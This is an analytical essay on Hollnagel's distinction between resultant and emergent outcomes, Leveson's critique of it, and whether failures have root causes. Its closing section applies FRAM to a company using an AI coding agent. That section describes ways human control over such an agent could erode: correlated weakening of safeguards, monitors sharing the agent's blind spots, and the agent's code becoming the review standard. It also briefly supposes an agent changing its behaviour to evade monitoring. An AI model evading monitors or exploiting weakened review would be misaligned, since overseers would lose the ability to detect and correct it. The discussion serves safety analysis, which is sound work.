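# Erik Hollnagel's resultant and emergent outcomes, and whether AI failures have root causes

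## What did Hollnagel mean by resultant and emergent outcomes?

In Erik Hollnagel's safety research, a resultant outcome is one that an investigator can trace to the failure of identifiable parts. An emergent outcome arises when ordinary variations in how people, organisations and machines work happen to coincide, though none of those variations is a failure. If the motor of an infusion pump burns out and a patient gets no drug, the outcome is resultant. An emergent outcome could begin with a hospital ward sending a patient with diabetes home at noon instead of in the evening because it needs the bed. The pharmacy puts the patient's insulin on the six o'clock van to save a trip, and a community nurse moves the home visit from eight o'clock to three to shorten the day's driving. All three changes are routine and help on most days, but this time the nurse arrives before the insulin and the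 patient misses a dose.

Hollnagel is a founder of resilience engineering, a school of safety research from the 2000s that studies how organisations keep working under changing conditions. His 2026 book *From Safety to Safely* has a part titled "The futility of accident investigation". He uses the distinction between resultant and emergent outcomes in two projects. The first is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, a way of modelling an activity as linked functions whose outputs vary. He published an early version in 2004, as a model of accidents, and a book on the method in 2012. The second is the contrast between two definitions of safety in his 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II*. Safety-I means that as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II means that as many things as possible go right. If a procedure goes wrong once in 10,000 times, an investigator using Safety-I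 would focus on that one case, while one using Safety-II would focus on the other 9,999.

### The words come from George Henry Lewes

In the 2014 book, Hollnagel credits the term "emergent" to the English philosopher George Henry Lewes (1817–1878). As Hollnagel summarizes him, Lewes held that emergent effects are not additive, not predictable from knowledge of their components, and not decomposable into those components. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) quotes this and much else from the book while criticizing it at length.

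*Resultants and Emergents*, a passage of Lewes's *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875), uses forces to explain resultants. A body pushed in two directions at once moves along the diagonal between them. Its motion is a resultant because it is the sum of the two motions, or their difference if the pushes are opposed, and each force's share is still visible in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Emergence* gives weight as the example, since an object weighs as much as its parts do together. An emergent comes about when the things that combine are of unlike kinds. Heat added to heat is just more heat, but heat added to different substances expands one, melts another and decomposes a third. Water is the standard example of an emergent, because it is unlike both oxygen and hydrogen, and you can't get its properties by adding or subtracting theirs.

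Lewes thought that emergents have causes. An emergent is still the product of its factors, and he wrote that "either as resultants or emergents, we know the causes in knowing the effects". He also thought the label was provisional. A formula might someday express how the two gases become water, but until then "we must regard the water as an emergent". John Stuart Mill had drawn much the same distinction in 1843 under other names, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* points out that for Mill, too, non-additive effects are effects of causal interactions. The same encyclopedia attributes a non-causal account of emergence to C. D. Broad, writing in 1925. But Broad's account concerns how a thing's features relate to underlying conditions at the same moment, whereas an accident unfolds over hours or years.

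Later philosophers distinguish weak emergence, where a property of the whole is unexpected given what is known about the parts, from strong emergence, where nobody could derive the property from the parts even in principle. Traffic jams and flocking birds are common examples of weak emergence. Hollnagel's cases, such as surgical infections and operations on the wrong side of the body, also look weakly emergent. Weak emergence is compatible with deterministic laws, because tiny differences in a system's starting state can make its behavior unpredictable even when it follows those laws exactly.

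Hollnagel's largest change to Lewes's distinction was to bring in failure, which Lewes's version did not involve. Suppose twelve people of ordinary weight step into a lift and the overload cut-out keeps it from moving. Lewes would call the load a resultant because it is the sum of their weights, although no person or part has failed. Now suppose two prescribing errors give a patient two drugs that together cause harm neither would cause alone. Lewes would call that harm emergent, although both errors are failures.

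### What Hollnagel rejects in Safety-I

The fullest short statement of Hollnagel's position is *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on health care. It attributes two assumptions to Safety-I. The first is that systems are decomposable. Engineers build a CT scanner by putting components together, and Safety-I assumes that an investigator can likewise understand a whole system by studying its pieces. The pieces may be machine parts, the departments and roles of a hospital, or the steps of a timeline. The second assumption is that functioning is "bimodal", meaning that each part either works or fails, perhaps with some degraded states in between. Hollnagel's example in the 2014 book is a light bulb, which works until it burns out and somebody replaces it.

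Put the two together and a method of investigation follows. If the system comes apart cleanly and every part has a right state and a wrong one, then a bad outcome must come from some part in the wrong state, and the investigator's job is to find it. Hollnagel calls the belief behind this the causality credo. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a handbook for users of FRAM, divides it into three steps:

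- Outcomes happen because something happened before them, and if the outcome is bad then its cause is bad too, a malfunction or an error.
- Given enough information and time, people can find these causes by reasoning and treat them.
- All accidents are therefore preventable.

In its strongest form the credo becomes the belief in root causes, single originating faults whose removal is meant to prevent a repeat.

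The opening step combines the idea that outcomes have prior causes with the separate idea that bad outcomes have bad causes. Hollnagel and colleagues accept the first as "obviously reasonable", but write that it is a mistake to suppose that causes are trivial or that someone can always find them. So a reader can reject the credo and still accept that outcomes have causes.

They object to the two assumptions because they think hospitals and other sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations and technology work as one whole, are increasingly "intractable". People know only some of the principles on which such a system runs, and it changes before anyone can finish describing it. Instructions for it are therefore always incomplete, and staff fill the gaps by adjusting what they do. On this view, it makes little sense to call those adjustments "working" or "failing", because the same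 adjustment serves well one day and badly another.

Hollnagel treats machines differently. He and his colleagues write in the white paper that work-or-fail reasoning "is valid for technological systems and their components". In his 2014 book, he likewise holds that technical parts must be completely specified to function, insofar as they work by themselves, though he allows that failures may be intermittent where complicated software is involved. The white paper is inconsistent about decomposition. It grants that taking technological systems apart has had some success in finding the causes of accidents, but a few lines later it calls the assumption behind this approach wrong in every case. The exception for machines also applies only to technology working on its own. In FRAM, a technical system can carry out a function by itself or together with people, and Hollnagel gives a washing machine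 and an "intelligent" assistant as examples of systems that do so by themselves.

### The four principles of FRAM

FRAM replaces the credo with four principles. The handbook sets them out at length, and the method's website has a shorter version, *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*.

The equivalence of successes and failures is the principle that things go right and go wrong in much the same way. The usual practice of finding and fixing faults assumes instead that good and bad outcomes have different sources. If they shared sources, removing those sources to prevent bad outcomes would also disturb the good ones. In the insulin example, regrouping visits lets one nurse see every patient on the list on most days. A rule against regrouping would have prevented the missed dose, but it would also leave some patients without a visit.

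The principle of approximate adjustments explains why this is so. Nobody can specify work in full, so people and organisations adjust what they do to the time, staff and information they have. Since all of these are limited, the adjustments are approximate. They are usually close enough, and colleagues compensate for any shortfall. Hollnagel and colleagues imagine an emergency department where staff had to read and apply all fifty pages of a guideline whenever a patient came in with a headache. The staff would have almost no time left to treat anyone.

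Hollnagel derives the principle of emergence from these ideas. The variability of a single function is rarely large enough to cause an accident alone, or even to count as a malfunction. But the variability of several functions can combine in unexpected ways, and the effects may be disproportionately large.

Hollnagel uses functional resonance to explain how everyday variations combine. When the variations of two or more functions coincide, they can dampen or amplify each other. If they amplify each other, the unintended interaction of variations too small to notice individually produces a noticeable one. Hollnagel takes the word "resonance" from mechanics, where small pushes at the right frequency build up a large swing. He calls the resonance functional rather than stochastic because people respond to events and to one another with some regularity, so the way the variations coincide is not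 purely random.

The swing analogy captures only half of the idea, that small pushes can produce a large movement. A swing is a textbook causal process, and as long as its movement stays fairly small, it is the sum of the movements that each push would have produced alone. That makes it a resultant in Lewes's sense. Something else, such as a threshold, has to be present for contributions not to add up. In the insulin example, the nurse or the van arriving an hour earlier or later makes no difference unless they arrive in the reverse order.

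### Causes that someone has to reconstruct

In the 2014 book, Hollnagel glosses "emergent" as "rising out of" and "resultant" as "being a consequence of". The white paper's definition is more useful. Hollnagel and colleagues write that many adverse outcomes can still be attributed to a breakdown of components, but a growing number cannot, and these are emergent. They mean that "the principles of decomposition and causality" cannot explain how the outcome came about, not that anything magical happened.

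They then argue that the causes of a resultant outcome are real in the sense that investigators can tie them to a failed component. An emergent outcome is just as real, but the conditions that produced it may have existed only briefly and in one place. Their examples are a nurse who had a headache, a doctor whose daughter was getting married while everyone celebrated, and two adjoining departments that were quarrelling over resources that day. Investigators have to work out afterwards that such conditions existed, so the causes are "reconstructed (or inferred) rather than found". Hollnagel had put it more strongly in 2014, when he wrote that the causes of emergent outcomes are patterns that left no permanent trace and are "elusive rather than real".

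The contrast between reconstructed and found causes is weaker than it looks. When Hollnagel and his co-authors describe Safety-I in the white paper, they allow that a component's failure may be visible afterwards or that someone may deduce it from the facts, and deducing is a kind of reconstruction. The two cases differ mostly in what the investigator infers, which is a broken part in one and a passing condition in the other. A headache doesn't show up in maintenance records, and an investigation that relies on physical evidence will miss it, but it was still real. Hollnagel and his co-authors seem to accept this when they turn to practice, since they write that it may still be possible to control the conditions that brought the transient causes into existence.

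### Two tensions in the texts

Hollnagel's texts are inconsistent about whether all outcomes are emergent or only some. In the white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues attribute some adverse outcomes to failures and malfunctions, and describe others as "best understood as the result of coupled performance variability". According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, failures and normal performance are both emergent, because nobody can explain either by referring only to specific components. The white paper is also internally inconsistent, since its list of premises accepts the role of failures but also includes the unqualified claim that outcomes emerge from human performance variability.

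The website's version depends heavily on the word "only". Even the burnt-out pump motor harms a patient only if nobody notices the silence, so hardly any accident is caused by one component alone. Read that way, the claim is plausible, but it leaves no resultant outcomes in sociotechnical systems, so calling a particular accident emergent would tell an investigator nothing about it. Lewes similarly remarked that, strictly speaking, every real effect is an emergent, since nobody ever knows all the factors accurately enough. Only the narrower version in the white paper can distinguish resultant accidents from emergent ones.

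The texts also differ on whether and how emergent outcomes can be explained. According to the white paper, they can still be explained, but the explanation is of "a different nature". In the handbook, Hollnagel describes functional resonance as a way to understand outcomes that are "non-causal (emergent)". The 2014 book contains both positions within a few pages. Hollnagel writes there that an explanation is still possible and that emergence rules out only linear causality, in which one event produces the next. He also writes that an explanation in terms of causality is inappropriate and "perhaps even impossible". Leveson, who maintains that interactions among components are causes like any other, focuses on his stronger statements against causal explanation.

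The weaker reading fits the rest of Hollnagel's work better. He writes in the handbook that the variability of one function is rarely large enough to be the *only* cause of an accident, which implies that it can be one cause among several. FRAM also ends with advice on which variability to reduce and which to encourage, and that advice makes sense only if variability affects what happens. On this reading, "non-causal" overstates his point, which is that no chain of failures leads to the outcome.

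### Four separate claims

Someone who calls an accident emergent in Hollnagel's sense may be making any of four claims, and his own texts slide between them.

- *No part failed.* This depends on a standard for what each part was supposed to do. An investigator who thinks the nurse should have telephoned the pharmacy will say that a part did fail.
- *The contributions do not add up.* This is Lewes's claim, and it concerns how the contributions combine, whether or not any of them was a fault.
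- *The causes left no trace.* This concerns evidence. A better log or a camera could make it false without changing anything about the accident.
- *No causal explanation exists.* This concerns the accident itself, and if it were true no amount of recording would help.

None of the first three implies the last, and they do not imply each other. If a valve cracks and starts a fire that destroys it, a part has failed but the cause has left no trace. On a crowded motorway, one driver brakes lightly, the next brakes a little harder, and half a mile back the traffic stops. Every car is in order and the jam is out of proportion to the first touch of the brake, but a camera on a bridge can record the whole sequence and an engineer can explain it. The missed insulin is similar. Nothing failed by the ordinary standards of the ward, the pharmacy and the nurse, and it took all three changes to cause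 the harm. The patient would have had the dose if the ward had kept them until evening, the pharmacy had used an earlier van, or the nurse had come at eight. The discharge note, the van's schedule and the nurse's diary would still show what happened.

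## Does an emergent outcome have no root cause?

The missed insulin dose had causes even though nothing had failed. A hypothetical example with numbers makes it easier to see what such an outcome lacks, if anything.

A review desk can handle 20 items a day and receives 16. The reviewer takes one item at a time, in order of arrival, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random. In the standard model of a single-server queue, the average time an item spends at the desk, including the wait, is 1/(capacity − arrivals), or a quarter of a day here. The managers want the average to stay below 1.5 days. Then arrivals rise to 19 a day because a neighboring department has entered its busy season, and capacity falls to 19.5 because the reviewer has started writing slightly fuller notes.

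| Arrivals per day | Capacity per day | Average time at the desk | Share of items taking over 1.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 0.25 days | 0.2% |
| 19 | 20 | 1 day | 22% |
| 16 | 19.5 | 0.29 days | 0.5% |
| 19 | 19.5 | 2 days | 47% |

Either change alone keeps the average within the limit, and the two together break it. The total rise is 1.75 days. The extra arrivals alone would add 0.75 days and the fuller notes alone about 0.04, which leaves about 0.96 days that belong to neither change by itself. Losing half an item a day hardly matters when the desk has four to spare, but it doubles the delay when the desk has only one. (These are long-run averages, and with so little slack the desk would need many months to settle at the new one.)

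Each change is a but-for cause of the breach, a condition without which it would not have happened. Without the extra arrivals the average would be 0.29 days, and without the fuller notes it would be 1 day. Anyone who knew the two new figures could have calculated the 2-day average in advance.

The delay at the desk has no single privileged cause. The share attributed to each change depends on which is counted first. If the arrivals are counted first, they account for 0.75 days and the notes for a full day. If the notes are counted first, they account for 0.04 days and the arrivals for 1.71. Averaging the two orders would only be a convention for dividing up the delay, because no closer study of the desk would reveal true shares.

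The desk has no originating fault of the kind people call a root cause, but undoing either change would prevent a repeat. A wider margin would also prevent one. If capacity had started at 25, the same two changes would have left the average at about 0.18 days. An engineer might well call the original margin a design error, and by that standard something did fail.

The but-for test counts too many conditions as causes. The breach would also not have happened if nobody had ever opened the desk, so investigators have to decide which conditions are worth reporting. The test can also miss causes. Leveson describes an event that can be produced either by conditions 1 and 2 together or by conditions 3, 4 and 5 together. If all five hold, removing any one of them changes nothing, so the test identifies no cause. Passing the test is therefore better evidence that a condition was a cause than failing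 it is evidence that the condition was not.

### Leveson on systems and their properties

Nancy Leveson is a safety engineer at MIT who developed STAMP, a model that explains accidents by inadequate control over hazards. Much of her 2020 critique concerns Hollnagel's claim that sociotechnical systems are not decomposable. She answers that practically every system is. An observer can divide an airport into shops and air transport, or into the airlines that use it. However, a *property* of the system may resist decomposition. An engineer can find an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, but studying parts separately works only if it does not distort the property in question. Among other things, the parts must operate independently, and there must be no feedback loops between them. The review desk does not meet the first condition, because the effect of slower handling depends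 on how much work is coming in.

Gridlock is Leveson's main example of an emergent property. Nobody can calculate it from the properties of individual cars, because it depends on the number of lanes, the time of day, how many people want to travel, and whether some of them have switched to another time because of earlier jams. But she can explain why Interstate 5 in Seattle jams every weekday at rush hour, and so could most people who drive on it. Engineers even design for emergent properties, such as the throughput of an air traffic control system, which they calculate and optimize.

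She concludes that emergent properties are themselves resultant, because they come from the way a system's components interact. The disagreement is partly about what "resultant" means. Lewes used it for effects that sum, and gridlock is not such an effect. But Hollnagel invited the objection by explaining "resultant" as "being a consequence of", which suggests that emergent outcomes are not consequences of anything.

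Leveson has a better argument about missing traces. Hollnagel had called the causes of emergent outcomes "elusive rather than real", and she points out that a cause can be both. Her example is Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. There are several plausible explanations, all involving known processes, but it is hard to choose among them without the wreckage. The difficulty would be the same if the cause were one broken component. Likewise, if nobody at the review desk had kept counts, the two changes would have left no record and the delay would still have been 2 days. So some accidents leave no trace of their causes, but that doesn't distinguish emergent outcomes from resultant ones.

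### Two meanings of "nonlinear"

Leveson also accuses Hollnagel of confusing two uses of "nonlinear". In mathematics, a system is nonlinear if its output does not change in proportion to its input. In accident models, "linear" describes a sequence in which A leads to B and B does not affect A. Hollnagel offers functional resonance as an alternative to linear causality because small variations can have disproportionate effects. That makes it nonlinear only in the mathematical sense. Leveson would treat resonance as a description of how one event produces the next, which leaves the sequence intact.

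The review desk example supports her. Its delay is nonlinear in the mathematical sense, but the causation runs in one direction, from more arrivals and slower handling to a longer queue. It would also be nonlinear in the other sense if people with late items sent reminders that the reviewer had to handle, because the delay would then create work that added to the delay. Neither kind of nonlinearity makes the outcome unpredictable, although Hollnagel writes of variability combining in "unpredictable (nonlinear) ways".

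A loop of this kind doesn't require a new concept of causation either. In *Sorry about message just sent*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Leveson (2013) quotes a critic who thought her STAMP model redefined causation, a concept that had served science well since David Hume. One of Hume's two characterizations of a cause is the but-for test, which we can apply to the loop by stopping the reminders and seeing whether the delay falls.

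### Leveson does not believe in root causes either

In 2026 Leveson restated her critique for health care, and in summarizing her approach she wrote, "There is no such thing as a root cause." Her reasons apply even to simple mechanical accidents. In an example from the 2020 critique, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Analysts would usually call the moisture the root cause, but they could also ask how it got in, or why a regulator approved the design. According to Leveson, they tend to stop at something easy to prevent, or where earlier causes become hard to trace, which is often at a human operator. She cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that this is because it is difficult to trace events back through a person.

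The tank accident is as clear a resultant case as any, since a part corroded and broke. If even that accident has no privileged starting point, then lacking one can't be what makes an outcome emergent. Hollnagel and Leveson both reject root causes, but they disagree about whether emergent outcomes have causal explanations and whether anyone can predict them.

A real hospital case in the 2026 paper shows how close the two can come. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient came to harm. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. But this operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, and nobody had told the nurse. The handoff between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, because it had never needed to. The electronic record did not specify who was responsible for giving it, and everyone thought someone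 else was doing it. The same thing happened three times at the hospital before an investigation using Leveson's methods identified these factors.

This case illustrates Hollnagel's equivalence of successes and failures well, because the same omission was harmless before the new operation and harmful after it. Whether any part failed depends on whether someone had a duty to tell the nurse. Every step of the explanation is causal, and it leads to specific repairs, including changes to the handoff and the record system.

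### What can be said for Hollnagel

Hollnagel does not appear to have published a reply, but others have commented on the dispute. In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) argues that risk gets too little attention in the literature on Hollnagel's two approaches and on Leveson's, and he wants safety science and risk science integrated. David Slater, who helps develop FRAM, treats the two sides as allies. In *The Full Set*, he proposes combining STAMP's account of control with FRAM's account of variability in one "predictive framework".

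Hollnagel's best reply starts from a modest claim in the 2015 white paper. He and his co-authors accept that most adverse events are relatively simple, or that people can treat them as simple without serious consequences, and they argue that only the remaining cases need Safety-II. Several of Leveson's counterexamples don't apply to this claim. She asks how approximate adjustments could explain a corroding tank or a car whose brakes leak fluid, and Hollnagel can answer that they don't have to, because those outcomes are resultant.

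Leveson also comes close to the white paper's view that emergent outcomes need a different kind of explanation. She explains them by the interactions among components instead of the behavior of each one. If that is all Hollnagel means by a different kind of explanation, he and Leveson agree.

Hollnagel and Leveson would still disagree about what investigators should study. Hollnagel wants them to find out how work usually goes well. Leveson sees little point in this, because the people who designed a system already know why it works. Her own hospital case counts against this view. To understand the omission, the investigators had to learn that leaving out the drug was normal and had been harmless, and the people who designed the handoff had not allowed for a case in which the omission would matter. Designers know how they meant the work to be done, but staff may do it differently.

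Hollnagel and his co-authors are less modest in the white paper's epilogue, where they write that "the world cannot be explained by cause-effect models". The interactions they describe do not support that claim, nor does their advice on controlling the conditions behind those interactions. The reply works only if Hollnagel gives up the claim.

### Are there any real examples?

Leveson complains repeatedly that Hollnagel gives no examples. She limits her critique to his two books on Safety-II, from 2014 and 2018, and reports that neither uses functional resonance to explain a specific accident. But she also writes that she looked in print and online for a published FRAM example of a complex real system and could not find one. She missed at least two analyses of airline crashes, both more than ten years old at the time.

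*The Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Accident* (Woltjer and Hollnagel, 2007) applied FRAM to a crash that killed 88 people in 2000. *Analysis of Comair flight 5191 with the functional resonance accident model* (Hollnagel, Pruchnicki and colleagues, 2008) did the same for a 2006 crash at Lexington, Kentucky. Herrera and Woltjer (2008) compared FRAM with STEP, a method that lays out an accident as several sequences of events. The broad charge that no examples exist is therefore wrong, though Leveson could perhaps object that analyzing an accident is not the same as modeling a whole aircraft or power plant.

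It is harder to find an example in which nothing failed. Mawhinney's *Error Sequence and the Loss of 88 Souls on Alaska Airline's Flight 261* quotes the official finding of the US National Transportation Safety Board on the crash. The threads of a nut in the mechanism that moves the horizontal stabilizer failed in flight, and they had worn out because the airline had not lubricated the assembly enough. In Hollnagel's terms, that is a resultant outcome. Woltjer and Hollnagel look at a wider set of factors, including design, certification and economics, and argue that variability in these can resonate. But their list also includes "limited and inadequate maintenance" and "negligent safety culture", which describe failures rather than ordinary variation. FRAM may well have helped to show how the factors interacted, but the crash still involved a failed part.

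The Comair crash comes closer, because no component of the aircraft had to break. The crew took off from runway 26 when they should have used the longer runway 22. According to Plane & Pilot's *What If?*, the official finding was that the crew's failure to check where they were caused the crash. Conversation unrelated to the flight contributed, as did the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing. Hollnagel and his colleagues asked instead how variability in individual, technical and organisational performance might have combined. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, analyzed the same crash with CAST, the accident analysis method that goes with Leveson's model. MIT OpenCourseWare uses his analysis as a teaching example. A CAST analyst lists the safety responsibilities of each part of the system, the unsafe actions that occurred, and the context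 and mistaken beliefs that explain them.

One takeoff from the wrong runway can be described as crew error, as resonance or as a lack of control. These descriptions lead to different recommendations, but they are all causal, and an investigator could accept parts of each. An accident can probably happen without any part failing by the standards of the people involved, as in the insulin and review desk examples. The published FRAM analyses of these two crashes don't establish this, because a critic can point to something that failed in each crash.

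### How predictable is an emergent outcome?

Safety researchers disagree about what emergence is, so it remains unclear which outcomes count as emergent. The review desk's delay is emergent if the word means that an outcome isn't the sum of its causes' separate contributions. If it means that no part failed, the answer depends on whether the thin margin was a fault. If it means that the outcome was a surprise, the answer depends on how much queueing theory the managers knew.

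The distinction between weak and strong emergence helps assess the claim that emergent outcomes have no causal explanation. On a common account, one can in principle derive a weakly emergent outcome from the parts and their interactions, though perhaps only by simulating the process step by step. A formula gives the desk's average delay without a simulation. A real office would probably need a simulation, because staff take urgent items out of turn, help one another when the pile gets high and go home early when it is low, and no simple formula covers all that.

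A simulation may not be feasible in practice. Leveson and her colleagues wrote a functional specification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system and calculated that the system had at least 10^40 possible states. She cites this figure to explain why she doubts that anyone could check every state of a detailed FRAM model. The figure is also a reason for caution about predicting emergent behavior by any method, although Leveson adds that her team could analyze its specification mathematically without checking every state. She concedes that traditional hazard analysis is poor at predicting accidents in which no component fails, even if investigators can explain them afterwards.

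Whether an emergent outcome is predictable depends partly on whether someone is trying to predict a type of event or a single event. At the desk, the model predicts the share of items that will take longer than 1.5 days, which rises from about 1 in 400 to nearly half, but not whether a particular item will be late. Similarly, a traffic engineer can predict the rush-hour jam without knowing which driver will brake first. Hollnagel calls emergent outcomes unpredictable, which is often true of the single event. Leveson calls them predictable, but she is mostly talking about the type.

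FRAM's developers have moved toward prediction. In *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hill and Slater (2024) extended it to model emergent behavior quantitatively. In *What is a Function in FRAM?*, Slater (2025) says it now allows "quantitative prediction" of the variability that leads to such behavior. If they are right, emergent outcomes can be at least partly derived from functions and their links, which makes the outcomes weakly emergent.

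The claim that no causal explanation exists would require strong emergence or something like it. For the claim to hold, even someone with unlimited computing power who knew every arrival, every handling time and every decision at the desk would be unable to work out the delay. But Hollnagel's examples of headaches, weddings and quarrelling departments are ordinary causes that an investigator may never hear about.

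## What happens when the idea is applied to AI systems?

Few researchers have applied Hollnagel's method to AI. One group has used it to model automated driving. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a company whose programmers work with an AI coding agent. Writers on AI safety use the word "emergent" more often than the method, but they mostly take the word from Leveson.

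### How analysts use FRAM

A FRAM analyst models an activity as it happens when it goes well, and then asks how the same activity could go badly. Hollnagel divides the work into four steps:

1. Identify the functions, meaning whatever people, organisations or machines must do for the activity to succeed, and describe each by up to six aspects.
2. Describe how the output of each function can vary.
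3. Look for places where these variations could reinforce each other, given how the functions depend on one another.
4. Recommend ways to monitor and manage the variability.

The six aspects are:

- *Input*: what starts the function, or what the function transforms.
- *Output*: the result.
- *Precondition*: something that must be true before the function can begin, but that does not start it.
- *Resource*: something the function needs or uses up while it runs.
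- *Control*: whatever regulates the function, such as a plan, a procedure or the expectations of colleagues.
- *Time*: a deadline, a duration or a required order.

Hollnagel's teaching example is a cup of instant noodles. Waiting for the noodles to soften has an Input (noodles covered with boiling water), an Output (tender noodles) and a Time (two to three minutes). Another function must supply the Time, so the analyst adds reading the instructions on the lid. Two functions are coupled when the Output of one is also an aspect of the other. For example, a half-open lid is the Output of opening the cup and a Precondition of pouring in the water. In the missed insulin example, the delivered insulin is the Output of the van's round and a Resource for the nurse's visit.

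Analysts usually describe variability by timing and precision. An Output may come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The next function can use an "acceptable" Output, but only by adjusting to it, and that adjustment may make its own Output vary more. Variation can therefore grow across several functions even when each produces an acceptable Output. To keep the model to a manageable size, the analyst treats some functions as background and assumes they stay constant during the activity.

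### A company with a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues asked whether safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power could reveal risks that tests of an AI model miss. They focused on loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to a company's internal systems in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against fault trees and similar methods because these require an analyst to trace bad outcomes to failed parts and identify a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

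The study's company is a generic one that the researchers pieced together from developers' public documents, regulations and research on AI control. They assumed that it had reasonable safeguards, including restricted environments for the agent, monitoring and human review of code. Using STECA, which checks an early design for gaps, they found that published safety frameworks leave some duties unassigned, such as reporting incidents or pausing a model. Using STPA, the hazard analysis based on Leveson's accident model, they found that slow internal procedures could delay a correct order to stop the agent until it was too late. They used FRAM to ask whether the company could lose control even if its safeguards worked as designed.

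Their FRAM model has six functions:

| Function | Who or what carries it out | How the output can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software using the agent | Developer | Task descriptions are detailed or terse, and approvals are careful or automatic |
| Generate and run code changes | AI agent | Code is sound or subtly wrong, and its explanation is accurate or misleading |
| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automated checks and a human reviewer | Review is thorough or cursory |
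| Monitor the agent's activity | Monitoring software and human analysts | Risk scores are more or less accurate, and may arrive late |
| Provide infrastructure and computing power | Platform engineers | Assumed stable |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Assumed stable during a single task |

The researchers asked what happens when several of these functions are at the acceptable end of their range at once. They arrived at four patterns:

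- *Correlated control drift.* Over months, staff relax several safeguards, each time for a sensible reason. The reasons are much the same everywhere (pressure to be productive, tiredness with false alarms, growing trust), so the safeguards weaken together.
- *Model swap discontinuity.* The company upgrades the agent overnight, but its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- *Codebase saturation.* The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which people and tools judge its later work.
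- *Rationale-anchored review.* The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code, and checks that the two agree instead of judging the code independently.

In the drift pattern, the effects of separate changes can fail to add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company has three independent checks and each misses one problem in ten, so 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. If one check starts missing two in ten, 2 in 1,000 get through. If all three do, 8 in 1,000 get through. Each change alone would add 1 problem per 1,000, but all three together add 7.

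### How the agent's work becomes the standard

Codebase saturation depends on a loop. The agent reads the company's shared codebase as context for a task, then produces a change and an explanation. The developer submits both, and the company integrates the change. For the next task, the agent reads a codebase that contains its own earlier work. Reviewers read the same codebase and rely on its existing code, tests and documentation to tell what is normal.

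Suppose the agent tends to round times to whole seconds, whereas the company's programmers had always kept the fractions. In the first month, a reviewer who compares the new code with older files may notice. But the agent also writes tests that require whole seconds and documentation that describes rounding as the convention. A year later, most of the neighboring code rounds too. Even if the billing system needs the fractions, the tests won't catch code that rounds, and they will fail a new programmer's change that keeps the fractions.

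Each reviewer in this example approved code that agreed with the tests and the surrounding files, so by that standard nothing failed. Someone who thinks programmers should check tests against the original requirements would call the first wrong test a failure. An investigator could probably find that test, because version control records the date of each change. In that sense, the problem has an originating fault. But removing the fault after a year would prevent very little, because hundreds of later files would still follow the same pattern and the agent would keep learning from them. People usually expect a root cause to be both where the trouble began and what they should fix, but here the two differ.

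The conditions in this example also last much longer than the headaches and quarrels in Hollnagel's white paper. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly give auditors figures such as the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of sampled reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. These figures are useful only if drift leaves evidence and acting on that evidence changes the outcome. The study therefore supports the claims that an outcome can occur without any part failing and that it need not be the sum of its contributions, but not the claims that the causes leave no trace or that no causal explanation exists.

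### How strong is the evidence?

The four patterns are hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of them occurs in practice, and they write that only developers have the data to check. They cite a 2025 Anthropic report that developers often approve some code changes and simple commands automatically. This shows that one function varies roughly as the model assumes, but not that several variations combine to cause a loss of control.

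The study also relies on documents, while FRAM is mainly a method for describing work as people actually do it. A model based on a company's publications can show which functions are supposed to depend on each other, but it may miss the shortcuts and workarounds that Hollnagel most wants analysts to find. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* is closer to what he intended, since its FRAM model of hospital wound care draws on 28 observations.

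Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help identify the couplings and suggest candidate patterns, and they warn that this may have skewed what they considered. They discarded some candidates, including one about information leaving the company, which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and one about the decay of the control infrastructure, which was ordinary software quality management. It is reassuring that they rejected some suggestions, but they relied on judgment to do so, and they acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly find different hazards.

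### Two assumptions that AI agents break

FRAM analysts normally assume that technology varies little, because engineers design it to be predictable. Carlucci and colleagues had to set aside this assumption for the agent. They describe its output as varying often, widely and with context, much as a person's does, but the agent works at machine speed and without the social accountability that restrains people. They suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor technological in the usual sense.

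An analyst can treat an AI system as variable without giving up the method. Hollnagel assumes that technology is stable unless there is reason to think otherwise, and he acknowledges that software is often too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Treating the system as variable matters more for his view that machines either work or fail, because an agent that writes sound code for one request and subtly wrong code for a similar one may have no broken part to find. Hollnagel's idea of an emergent outcome may therefore fit AI agents better than his remarks about technology suggest.

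However, AI systems may also vary in the same way. Carlucci and colleagues note that an AI reviewer or monitor may share blind spots with the agent it checks. The calculation with three checks was based on them missing problems independently. If all three missed exactly the same problems, one in ten would get through from the start, instead of one in 1,000. A shared blind spot is closer to a single fault in three places than to a coincidence of separate variations.

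The other assumption is that people act in good faith. In Hollnagel's account, people adjust their work because conditions are imperfect and they want the work to turn out well. An agent that changed its behavior to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. Carlucci and colleagues accept that this limits FRAM. None of their four patterns requires a scheming agent, but an analyst who applied FRAM in the usual way could mistake a scheming agent's conduct for ordinary variation. STPA does not have this limit, and the researchers' STPA scenarios include false or fabricated feedback.

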